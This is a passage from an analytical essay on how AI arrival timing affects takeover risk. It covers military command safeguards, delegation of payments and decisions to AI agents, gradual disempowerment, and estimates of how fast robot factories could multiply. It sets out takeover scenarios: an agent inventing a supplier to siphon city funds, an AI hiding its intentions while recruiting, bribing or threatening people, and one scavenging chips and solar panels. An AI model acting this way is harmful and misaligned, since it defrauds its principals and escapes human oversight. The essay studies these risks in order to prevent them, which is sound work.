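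Forethought's proposals address this problem more directly, and a country could adopt them on its own. Different officers would each command a small group of weapons, or several senior people would have to approve an order to a large group. The army would buy its AI from more than one developer, so that no single company could corrupt all of it, and would fit an off switch that did not rely on the AI's judgement. Forethought's researchers more tentatively suggest a rule against fully autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising, and they could still refuse.

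Some of these rules, such as requiring three signatures for an order, would slow an army down, and it may lose to one without them. A leader who wanted a coup could also try to remove the rules first. Forethought accepts this but thinks that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so removing such opportunities would prevent a good share of attempts. The rules would also be harder to remove once other powerful people had come to rely on them. Both effects take time to build up, and they depend on governments writing the rules before the machines are in service. Governments could do that whatever the arrival date, but they would be less likely to manage it in a hurry.

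## Decisions already handed to software in companies and governments

Companies and public agencies let software approve payments, shortlist job applicants, order stock, trade shares and decide who gets benefits. A misaligned AI doing one of these jobs could abuse the authority that came with it, and so could a person who secretly controlled the AI. The AI wouldn't have to break into a system it already ran, and other computers would accept its orders because the organisation had set them up to do so.

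Suppose a city lets an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with many steps on its own) pay any invoice below £5,000. The agent could invent a supplier, pay it £4,000 twenty times in a year, and use the money to rent computers that the city didn't control. Staff who checked one invoice in a hundred at random would have about an 18% chance of looking at at least one of the twenty. If they checked one in ten, the chance would be about 88%. They would also have to recognise the invoice as false, which becomes less likely as the people who used to process invoices leave or forget how.

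### From advice to action

At first, software usually only advises. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all use AI but don't let it decide what to trade, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on AI in finance. Their traders can ignore its suggestions, and they keep practising the judgement needed to spot bad ones.

The next stage is software that acts unless someone stops it. Programmers used to review each change to a company's live software before it took effect, but some companies now let AI agents make changes that only automated tests have checked. In an August 2026 survey by the technology publication VentureBeat, 56% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they already allowed this for certain changes or were preparing to within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).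 Engineers can still undo a bad change once they notice it.

In the last stage, software acts and nobody can judge whether it acted well. Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports that 72% of the data chiefs in one survey would approve critical decisions by AI agents even when they couldn't review the reasoning. Only 11% thought autonomous agents were ready for sensitive areas such as hiring and regulatory compliance. A person who signs off on such a decision is formally free to refuse, so the software doesn't strictly control it, but her approval is no safeguard if she can't tell a good decision from a bad one.

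### How much authority AI agents have

The best evidence on how far organisations have gone comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that, of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% used AI agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that acted within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Firms could report more than one kind of use. Only 2% had agents that could start and finish tasks with little human involvement as they worked. No more than 9% expected to let agents make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the coming year.

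Two other surveys found much more delegation. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by the consulting firm EY and the research company Oxford Economics. In it, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let agents start financial transactions and 19% let them sign contracts. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% could audit all of their agents' actions. But *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited their agents to looking things up.

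These results conflict less than they seem to. An agent that resets a forgotten password without asking anyone is acting without sign-off, but it is far from having "broad autonomy". Banks are also more closely supervised than most companies. Together, the surveys suggest that many organisations let agents act within limits, but few give them broad autonomy.

This kind of automation has spread faster than robots, because a company can give an agent access to its payment system without waiting for anyone to build a machine. If advanced AI arrived at the end of 2027, organisations would already have delegated plenty of authority that it could use. A later arrival might therefore make less difference here than in factories, although it would give organisations time to move from narrow permissions to broad ones.

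The risk depends on the number of separate suppliers as well as the number of decisions handed to software. British financial firms bought 53% of the AI systems they considered most important from outside suppliers, up from 35% two years earlier, and three companies provided 79% of the cloud and computing services they reported. Only 24% of the firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. If fifty banks used the same misaligned model to approve payments, it would have that authority at all fifty without hacking any of them.

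Many agents could also do damage together without any of them being misaligned. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Bank of England's concern that agents at different firms could react alike to similar information and worsen market swings. In a simulation by Wharton researchers, trading programs that never communicated came to manipulate prices by repeatedly reacting to one another. The FCA's *The Mills Review* predicts that risk will shift from harm within one firm towards harm to the whole system as firms and consumers delegate more.

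### Losing control without a hostile AI

Researchers have described several ways people could lose control by delegating decisions to software, and only some of them involve a power-seeking AI.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes two groups of scenarios. The first involves "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that people couldn't stop. Someone might deploy such a system without realising how powerful or misaligned it was. The second concerns dangerous social conditions, including one in which machines displace people from the economy. Companies automate their own work and come to prefer dealing with other automated companies, which respond faster. Eventually these companies could supply one another with everything they need. People could then no longer use strikes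 or boycotts to change an economy that was harming them, because the companies would need neither their work nor their custom.

Critch and Krueger also worry about enfeeblement, in which people lose mental and physical abilities because machines do so much for them. They argue that AI could endanger humanity without ever reaching human-level intelligence. They aim to identify what might go wrong and do not claim that any of it is likely.

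In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argue that competition pushes companies and armies to delegate decisions to AI before it is safe. If one insurer uses AI to settle claims in a minute and its rival takes a week because people read every file, the rival must copy it or lose customers, even if its managers think the AI needs more supervision. They add that competition may favour AI systems with selfish or deceptive traits, if those systems are better at winning business and getting copied. Competition could therefore produce a hostile system even if none existed at the start.

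Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have always needed people. In the United States, wages are equal to about 60% of GDP and consumer spending to about 70%, so companies have to pay workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and have often given people schools and political rights partly to get their cooperation. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies, with a mostly automated army, would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

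People might still live comfortably for a while as their influence over the economy shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment." They call it "absolute disempowerment" when people can no longer afford food or land because AI-run businesses outbid them. They expect losses of influence in one area to worsen losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could use those profits to lobby against laws that would protect workers.

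The accounts differ in whether they need a hostile system, and so in what would prevent the harm.

| Account | Does it need a hostile AI? | Would aligning each AI with its owner be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| City purchasing agent that pays itself | Yes | Yes, if the owner is honest |
| Unstoppable misaligned AI (Critch and Krueger) | It needs a misaligned one | Mostly |
| Economy that runs without people (Critch and Krueger) | No | No |
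| Competitive pressure (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside) | No, but competition may create one | No |
| Institutions that stop needing people (Kulveit and colleagues) | No | No |

People could lose control by handing decisions to software, even without a hostile AI. Nobody would have seized control, so this wouldn't be a takeover in the usual sense, but it could be just as hard to reverse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which many small disruptions weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. A hostile AI that appeared after twenty years of delegating decisions to software could be that event.

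These accounts were not written to compare arrival dates. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, but longer timelines may mean that progress has slowed. A company gains nothing by giving decisions to an AI that makes them worse than its staff do, so if AI stalled for ten years, the competitive pressure to hand over decisions would also ease. This objection is weakened by the fact that organisations also hand decisions to software that makes them badly.

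### A fraud detector that was usually wrong

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that searched benefit claims for fraud. When the system found a mismatch between what a worker and an employer had reported, it sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker no longer used. It treated anyone who failed to answer within ten days as guilty of fraud. The penalty was four times the money in dispute, and the agency could take it from people's wages and tax refunds.

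The state later reviewed the fraud findings from the system's first two years. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, the agency had falsely accused about 44,000 people.

The error rate was roughly half as high when staff were involved, though the comparison is imperfect because they may have handled different kinds of cases. Even with staff involved, almost half the decisions were wrong. Someone who opens a file that a computer has already marked as fraud may well look for reasons to agree.

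MiDAS was a set of fairly simple rules with no goals of its own, and the agency let it decide fraud cases without human review until August 2015. Its mistakes were easy to discover, since thousands of people knew they hadn't committed fraud and said so. If an AI had instead slightly overpaid thousands of people whose support it wanted, few of them would have complained.

### How teams of AI agents let problems through

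In Michigan, a public agency trusted one bad program. Organisations increasingly divide work among several AI agents, and responsibility can get lost between them.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All nine agents in the team ran on the same model and worked towards the same goals. In one job they built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would bring the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving patients and staying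 within the budget.

The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models; about 35 points with two other recent models; and 5 points or less with the two weakest.

To find out why, the researchers had another AI read the agents' records. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Agents tended to stick to the part they had been given. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap between single agents and teams.

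Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, and letting it change any agent's part, raised the teams' safety score by about 26 points, enough to close the average gap of 24. Teams that also had a written safety specification did even better. Giving agents a group chat or having them review one another's work did not reliably help.

The results were weaker when the agents built a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. The gap was between 3 and 17 points, and diffused responsibility consistently helped explain it for only one model. The experiment also tested only Anthropic models. It shows that a team of well-behaved agents can do worse than one of its members would alone, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

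The remedy also carries a risk that the experiment could not measure. A safety lead that can change everyone's work helps against carelessness, but a misaligned lead would have the most powerful job in the team. Forethought's advice on armies was to split command among several people. A company worried about both problems would probably want a human safety lead, or several leads running on models from different suppliers.

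### Whether organisations could take the decisions back

The main objection to this argument is that delegation is reversible. A company that lets software approve invoices can revoke the software's access at any time. Managers also learn from weaker AI's mistakes where people are needed, and if advanced AI arrived in 2045, they would have had twenty years to learn. On this view a late arrival is safer, because an organisation that first used advanced AI in 2027 would be learning on the most dangerous system it had ever used.

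There is some evidence that companies are already learning. The share of VentureBeat's respondents who allowed or planned unreviewed software changes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect different people answering, and some companies may have dropped plans rather than withdrawn permissions, but Plumb also describes companies as increasingly hesitant. They have had reasons to hesitate. In one group of companies, 65% had seen AI agents act out of scope (Mascellino, 2026). In EY's survey, 99% of leaders had seen at least one problem or near miss in the past year that someone had to deal with, though EY didn't ask how serious they were.

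Companies have also brought people back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for the job again after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered.

Klarna could do this because many people know how to answer customers' questions, and newcomers can learn in weeks. Workers are harder to replace in jobs that take years to learn. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced specialists at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations they did without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The doctors were also busier in the second period, which may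 explain part of the drop, and the researchers didn't test whether the skill came back.

Some skills last better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising faulty instruments. These lapses in attention and judgement are more worrying for delegated decisions, because checking an AI's work mostly requires judgement. American regulators have encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. But airlines have a much stronger reason to pay for practice than an invoice department does, because passengers can die when pilots lose their skills.

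A profession may also lose its workers before machines can do all of their work. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for what happens when companies stop training people, and people stop choosing to train, because they expect AI to take the jobs. Suppose a profession trains nobody new after 2027 and loses 5% of its members each year. It would have about two-thirds of them left at the end of 2035 and about 40% at the end of 2045, when most would be near retirement. Michigan's agency cut roughly a third of its staff around the time it introduced MiDAS, which left fewer people to handle complaints when the system went wrong.

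Whether a company can take decisions back from software depends on how soon it tries. In the first few years, it can usually return the work to people who remember how to do it. After fifteen years, it might have to hire from a profession that had shrunk everywhere, while its competitors kept working at full speed. Switching off an agent can also take time. In EY's survey, only 65% of leaders said they could immediately stop an agent or cut off its access.

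Organisations with better controls on AI agents may delegate more to them. EY found that 6% of organisations had monitoring, detection and recovery in place for most or all of their agents. Of these, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the rest. That is reasonable if the controls work, and the organisations with them did catch bad actions more often. But an organisation that learned to manage weak AI well might hand over more authority than a careless one, and would be relying on its controls to work against a much more capable system.

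Weaker AI mostly teaches people about mistakes, and a misaligned system waiting for an opportunity would avoid making any that people could see. It might also inherit its authority from a predecessor. Suppose a hospital group has used AI to buy drugs since 2028, and each new version has made fewer errors than the last. In 2045 its supplier offers a far more capable version. The hospital would probably install it as an upgrade and keep the same spending limits, although the good record belonged to a different system. Starting the new version with low limits and close checks until it had its own record would remove much of this danger, but only if the hospital still had people who knew what a sensible drug order looked like.

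## Whether a capable AI could build the machines it lacked

If advanced AI arrived early, there would be few robots, armies would still be made up mostly of people, and companies could still take back decisions they had handed to software. This would protect people only if the AI couldn't make up for the missing automation. If it could build its own machines within months, or get people to do the work instead, arriving early would put it at little disadvantage, and the third premise would be false.

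*Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?* raises this possibility without settling it. How much robots would add to the risk depends on how often the AI would succeed without them. If a superintelligence would succeed in 95% of its takeover attempts without robots, they could add at most 5 percentage points, but if it would succeed in 20%, they could add up to 80.

### Working through people

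A LessWrong contributor described how a superintelligence might manage without robots. Within days or weeks it could earn or steal a great deal of money, break into most of the world's computer systems and run copies of itself on them. It could then hire, bribe, trick or threaten people into doing its physical work, including releasing new diseases and stopping anyone from building a rival AI. Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* mentions people who have already tried, unpaid, to carry out what they took to be an AI system's wishes, after coming to believe it was sentient and growing attached to it.

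The contributor compared this with Joseph Stalin, who gained control of the Soviet Union through ordinary human intelligence and charm. A skeptic of the plan replied that Stalin took years, starting from a powerful post, making alliances and breaking them one at a time, and turning to mass violence only later. An AI following his example would have to hide its intentions for just as long, from people watching it more closely than Stalin's colleagues watched him.

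A commenter on *Is it ethical to work on general purpose robots*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought AGI would probably automate a lot of physical labour but expected this to happen after a takeover. If so, the AI would gain power through people and have the robots built once nobody could object. The number of robots that existed when AGI arrived would then matter very little.

### From directed workers to robot factories

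The AI might instead build the machines first. In May 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought described how this could happen in three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and the AI watches what they do, corrects their mistakes and plans the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect better instruction to roughly double output per worker, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better management could triple the output of a typical firm, because the best firms are about three times as productive. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying the three gains gives a twelvefold increase, which they round down to ten.

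Readers criticised the figure as both too high and too low. One pointed out that steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, so better-instructed workers would add little there. Another doubted that many office workers would take up manual labour. But the figure could be too low if the best workers are many times better than average, because copying them would then achieve more than Davidson and Hadshar assume.

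Even if the estimate is right, an AI at this stage still depends on people. Their work becomes more valuable, and any of them can stop by taking off the headset. An AI that arrived in 2027 could become much richer this way without gaining control of any more machines.

In the second stage, the one that matters for a takeover, robots and other machines do the remaining physical work, including making robots and the factories that produce them. One factory would make motors and another would make the tools for the motor factory. Together they could make more of everything in the system, though no robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar guess that with today's physical technology, the system's first doubling would take about a year.

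In the third stage the machines become very small, because small things are quicker to build. Populations of some bacteria double within hours. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate that the best possible machines could double in number in days or weeks.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

One estimate of how fast factories could reproduce themselves compares what they produce with what they cost. A factory worth $1 billion that produced $1 billion of new machinery and buildings each year could in principle reproduce itself in a year. In 2022 American manufacturers produced $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital they used, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. This ignores the cost of labour, roughly half the total, but an automated factory could make up for that by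 running all night. Davidson and Hadshar also assume that very capable AI managers would speed up production by two to four times, which brings the doubling time down to a year or less.

The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back the cost of making it. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock would do three times as much work, and if it were also twice as good as the average worker, its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

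Davidson and Hadshar themselves give two reasons why that is too fast. The price of a robot today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory will be used for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, factories would have to pay for themselves within one year. Factories also take one or two years to build, and building them in a few weeks would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, though cheap AI engineers and managers might then halve it. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the other.

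Both estimates assume that AI can control a robot as well as a person controls their own body, and that it matches the best human experts at mental work but doesn't surpass them. They also assume that people don't hold the process back and that all the robots' work goes into making more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar are vaguer about the real world than about this simplified case, and expect the first doublings to take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

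Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar answer from more detailed data. He used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate the fastest the whole system could grow if machines did all the work. Output would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting their first method, and both estimates rely on American production data.

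*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that robots with such high returns would attract outside investment, so early on their number could grow faster than their own earnings would allow, up to the rate at which factories could build them.

### Objections to a one-year doubling

Davidson accepts that the assumption about reinvestment is generous. People today consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest far more to keep up with one another, and calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

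Energy may limit how fast machines could copy themselves. A reader of Forethought's note pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy that went into making it, so a solar-powered factory couldn't copy itself in much less than a year even if nothing else slowed it down. Wind turbines generate the energy used to make them in about six months. Others replied that this is a limit of today's panels. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, runs on sunlight and can double in under two days.

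Mines are another possible limit. A mine usually takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a workable plan, nearly two more years for permits and preparation, and then about two and a half years to build. Davidson answered that the number of robots could still double quickly. If a mine takes three years to build and the number of robots doubles every year, the robots can start eight times as many mines as they have now, and those mines will be ready when there are eight times as many robots. This works if someone already knows where to dig. Binder is not very worried about minerals either, since mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. He thinks oil would run short, and that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

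A more basic doubt is whether AI will be able to control robots skilfully soon after it masters mental work. In a numerical example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), computers take over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The gap depends on the example's assumptions that physical work needs a hundred million times as much computing as exists at the start and that the supply grows by about 20% a year. If the supply nearly tripled every year, computers would take over physical work after about 18 years. Binder argues that there should be hardly any gap, because some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, already require an understanding of how objects move. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, so he thinks the hardware has long been good enough for a skilled controller.

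These objections don't rule out machines multiplying quickly. Together, they make it about as plausible that the number of machines would first double in two to five years as in one year. They also make a doubling within months hard to believe without much better technology.

### What a head start is worth

The extra machines in a later world would give a hostile AI a head start, and its value is easy to calculate if the doubling time stays constant. Call the doubling time d and the number of machines at the start N0. After one doubling there are 2 × N0 machines, after two there are 4 × N0, and so on. The number of doublings needed to reach some larger number, N*, is log2(N*/N0), which is how many times you have to double 1 to get N*/N0. The time needed is therefore

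d × log2(N*/N0)

An AI that started with k times as many machines would need log2(k) fewer doublings and would save d × log2(k).

If the recent growth of factory robots continued, their number would rise eightfold, from 6 million in 2027 to 48 million in 2045. An AI starting in 2045 would then need three fewer doublings to reach any larger number of robots than one starting in 2027. Reaching 6 billion, for example, would take about seven doublings instead of about ten. The later AI would save three years if each doubling took a year, and three months if each took a month.

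Humanoids could give a much bigger head start, because so few exist now. On the fast path that IDC's forecast implies, the stock would grow from 150,000 at the end of 2027 to 45 million by 2045, a 300-fold increase, or about eight doublings. On the slow path, it would reach about a million by 2045, which is fewer than three doublings.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time saved by 8 times as many machines | Time saved by 300 times as many |
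|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Recent growth in the number of robots | 18 years | 49 years |
| 2 years | Binder's automated economy without fossil fuels | 6 years | 16 years |
| 1 year | Forethought's first robot factories | 3 years | 8 years |
| 1 month | Illustration | 3 months | 8 months |
| 1 week | A possibility that Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |

At today's pace of robot-building, starting with the eightfold stock would save an AI 18 years, the gap between 2027 and 2045. The faster the AI could multiply machines, the less time the larger stock would save it. The weekly figure in the table comes from Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation, and depends on technology that doesn't exist.

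Whether a three-year delay matters depends on what people would do with the time. An AI willing to wait could spend that time building the robots it lacked and then attack, so the delay would only postpone the danger. But the AI would need people throughout those years, and they might catch it, or a better-aligned system might overtake it. There would be almost no chance of either if the AI needed only three weeks to build the robots.

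A head start also matters between rival groups of people. Binder notes that if production doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival. A government that planned to misuse AI against its neighbours would gain a great deal from automating first, unless the neighbours' factories were doubling just as fast from a larger base.

### Where the formula goes wrong

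The formula treats every machine as equally useful, but most of today's robots are fixed arms that can't help build a factory on their own. If only one arm in a hundred were useful to the AI, the difference would still be eightfold, with 60,000 useful machines in 2027 and 480,000 in 2045. But numbers that small would soon stop mattering, because car makers and electronics firms could produce far more new robots.

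Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many robots factories could make. They assumed that robots could do most manual work from the end of 2027, that buyers wanted as many as they could get, and that people still ran the factories. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to lift a limb. Current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if every reducer were used in a humanoid.

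If this effort had given an AI 2 million new humanoids, the AI would have 2.06 million useful machines with the 2027 stock of robot arms and 2.48 million with the 2045 stock. The older arms would barely matter, because having 20% more machines saves only about three months if the number of machines doubles every year.

The AI would still depend on people while they built the new robots. Denain and Rivière calculate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. Recruiting them would be easy, because selling robots that can do most manual work would be extremely profitable and nobody would need to know that the AI had other plans. But building the factories would take six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West, and anyone who became suspicious could stop the work.

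A later world would also have more factories able to make capable robots, and the factories could be more useful to an AI than the robots themselves. Binder expects growth in production to be slowest at the start, even with enormous investment, because there are now few autonomous robots and few machine tools for making more. He thinks overall production would take several years to double. If companies had already been through those years before advanced AI arrived, the AI would skip them.

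Growth would probably also speed up. Products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate from past industries that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. At the fast end, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and all later doublings combined take less than three more months.

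What this does to a head start depends on why growth speeds up:

- If the cause is experience of making robots, a world with eight times as many has already gained it. An AI there skips the three slowest doublings and saves a year and nine months, out of a total that can never reach two years.
- If the cause is research that begins only when advanced AI arrives, both worlds speed up on the same schedule and the extra robots save the last doublings instead. For a thousandfold increase, the last three take about five days altogether.

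The truth is probably somewhere in between, and closer to the second case for more capable AI. A reader suggested that a superintelligence would learn more from each robot it made, much as modern engineers can build a sound rope bridge on the first attempt when earlier cultures might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson thought the AI would more likely get a single large boost and then improve at the usual rate. Either way, decades of human experience making robots would matter less to such an AI.

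If a country had eight times as many robots but only enough electricity for its existing factories, the shortage would leave most of the robots idle. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double at the start of an industrial explosion, so an AI would save about four years if generation had already doubled. Having eight times as many robots would save it three years if machines doubled every year. Ordinary infrastructure could therefore matter more than robots, and governments are already building a lot of it for reasons unrelated to automation.

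There is one case in which the existing stock might decide whether robots can multiply at all. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, give a condition for robots to increase their own numbers without relying on human-run factories. Each robot has to help make more than one replacement before it wears out. In their model, the number of replacements per robot is

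(r / δ) × exp(K × a)

Here r is the number of new robots each robot adds per year when there are very few robots, δ is the share that wear out each year, a is the number of robots in billions, and K measures how much more productive each robot becomes as their number grows.

As an invented example, suppose each robot adds 0.16 robots a year and a fifth of all robots wear out each year. Then r / δ is 0.8, and a small population would shrink if people stopped making more. If K is 1, the result passes 1 at about 223 million robots, so a hostile AI with 300 million robots could do without human-run factories, but one with 45 million could not. An AI that arrived late, when there were more robots, could then have a self-sustaining robot population that an earlier AI could not get without people's help. But nobody has data on K, because robots don't yet make robots in this way, and it could be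 zero, in which case a large stock would be no better at multiplying than a small one.

### How far ahead of people the AI is

Davidson and Hadshar's stages assume an AI no smarter than the best human experts. Several of their readers thought this assumption made the predicted pace too slow. One suspected that a superintelligence could start making molecular machines in a few days with a single laboratory, and would then have little use for ordinary robots.

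Another reader worked out what might happen if the AI designed living robots instead. If it started with a thousand engineered creatures of one milligram each, about the size of fruit flies, and their total mass doubled every two days, it could have enough tissue for ten billion 100-kilogram robots after about 100 days. This is the head-start formula again, with 50 doublings of two days each. An AI that could do this would save no time by starting with eight times as many welding arms, because the arms would not be multiplying.

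Davidson granted some chance that AI would skip the robot stage, but he had doubts about the living robots because larger and more complicated organisms take longer to reproduce. He also thought it unclear how the AI would get millions of flies to merge into one working body or follow the AI's instructions. Someone else argued that designing such creatures would already require a superintelligence's understanding of biology, so the method couldn't explain how an AI became that capable.

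The disagreement extends beyond these technologies to whether a superintelligence could do without supply lines. Some people think most of the danger from AI depends on this, and that a superintelligence probably couldn't do it for at least the first year. A LessWrong contributor who held this view contrasted inventing a new technology with learning to play Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, could play millions of practice games, each with a clear and immediate result, and losing did no harm. Most experiments take time and materials, and their results are hard to interpret. On this view, a superintelligence that hadn't finished its experiments would still need the trade and industry that people run, and would damage its own prospects by disrupting them.

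The contributor who had described how an AI could work through people replied that it wouldn't need much industry to begin with. In the contributor's example, everyone has died and one AI, as clever as a great scientist, is left running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It could collect chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each set would run another copy. Eventually it would have to make its own chips, but it could choose a simple method over a cheap one. Electron-beam machines, which draw circuits directly onto silicon, are extremely slow but easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines. With nobody left to hurry it, the AI could fill warehouses with them.

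The sceptic answered that power stations need constant maintenance by people, so the grid would collapse within days and the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most. This reply is strong if the AI runs in a data centre on the public grid, but weak if it can run on one chip connected to a solar panel. The two also disagreed about how much computing power a superintelligence needs. If one copy needs a whole data centre, scavenging won't work.

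Neither side has evidence from an AI anywhere near this capable, but the two positions differ on how much existing robots would matter. If the sceptic is right, an AI that lacked machines would have to spend a year or more getting them, and any that already existed would save it much of that time. If the other contributor is right, two working robots might be enough, and the difference between 6 million and 48 million robots would not matter.

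Existing machines therefore matter most when AI is only somewhat more able than people. Such an AI could run a factory or plan a campaign, but it couldn't invent molecular machines and would recruit people no better than a very good con artist. Its robots would take years to double in number, so robots already in service would save it years. Existing machines matter least to an AI so far ahead that it could make better ones in weeks. But even a superintelligence would need them if it had to act in the first few days, before anyone could respond. It couldn't build a car overnight, but it could drive the cars already on the road if it could get into their software. One reader made a similar point about Tesla's cars, which lack AI good enough to drive them everywhere but would not need replacing if such AI appeared.

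### Why a later arrival may mean a slower takeoff

How long AI stays only somewhat more able than people depends on takeoff speed. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra defines takeoff speed as how quickly physical technology improves once AI can do all the mental work of scientists. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months with little visible effect, then invents in months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI can't improve that quickly until it has also automated the physical side of its own production, such as chip plants, so the change takes years. Existing machines could therefore matter a great deal on the slow view, but would hardly matter on the fast one.

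Cotra thinks that slower takeoff probably goes with later arrival, and Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* gives a reason besides the general difficulty of the research. AI could speed up its own progress by writing better software, designing better chips, or making more chips. Software can improve in weeks, faster than the other two, and AI will probably automate it first. If advanced AI arrives early, it will probably be through software. If software is not enough, advanced AI will arrive later and depend more on chip production, which requires factories.

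A forecasting model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), supports the link. Each simulation produces an arrival date and a takeoff speed. One measure of speed is how much less time each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes than the one before. Counting only improvements in the AI's judgement about research, that reduction was 30% or more in 17% of all simulations, and in about 35% of those in which AI reached the level of a superhuman programmer in 2027. But the model was built to have some correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff, so the result partly reflects what its makers already believed. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reduced the chance of very fast takeoff because AI companies have to train a new model before they benefit from better software.

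Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's makers, doubts the correlation. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated vast computing power by then and the first methods that worked would probably use it inefficiently. Once AI found more efficient methods, it could exploit this compute overhang. Altman thinks short timelines reduce the danger of such an overhang.

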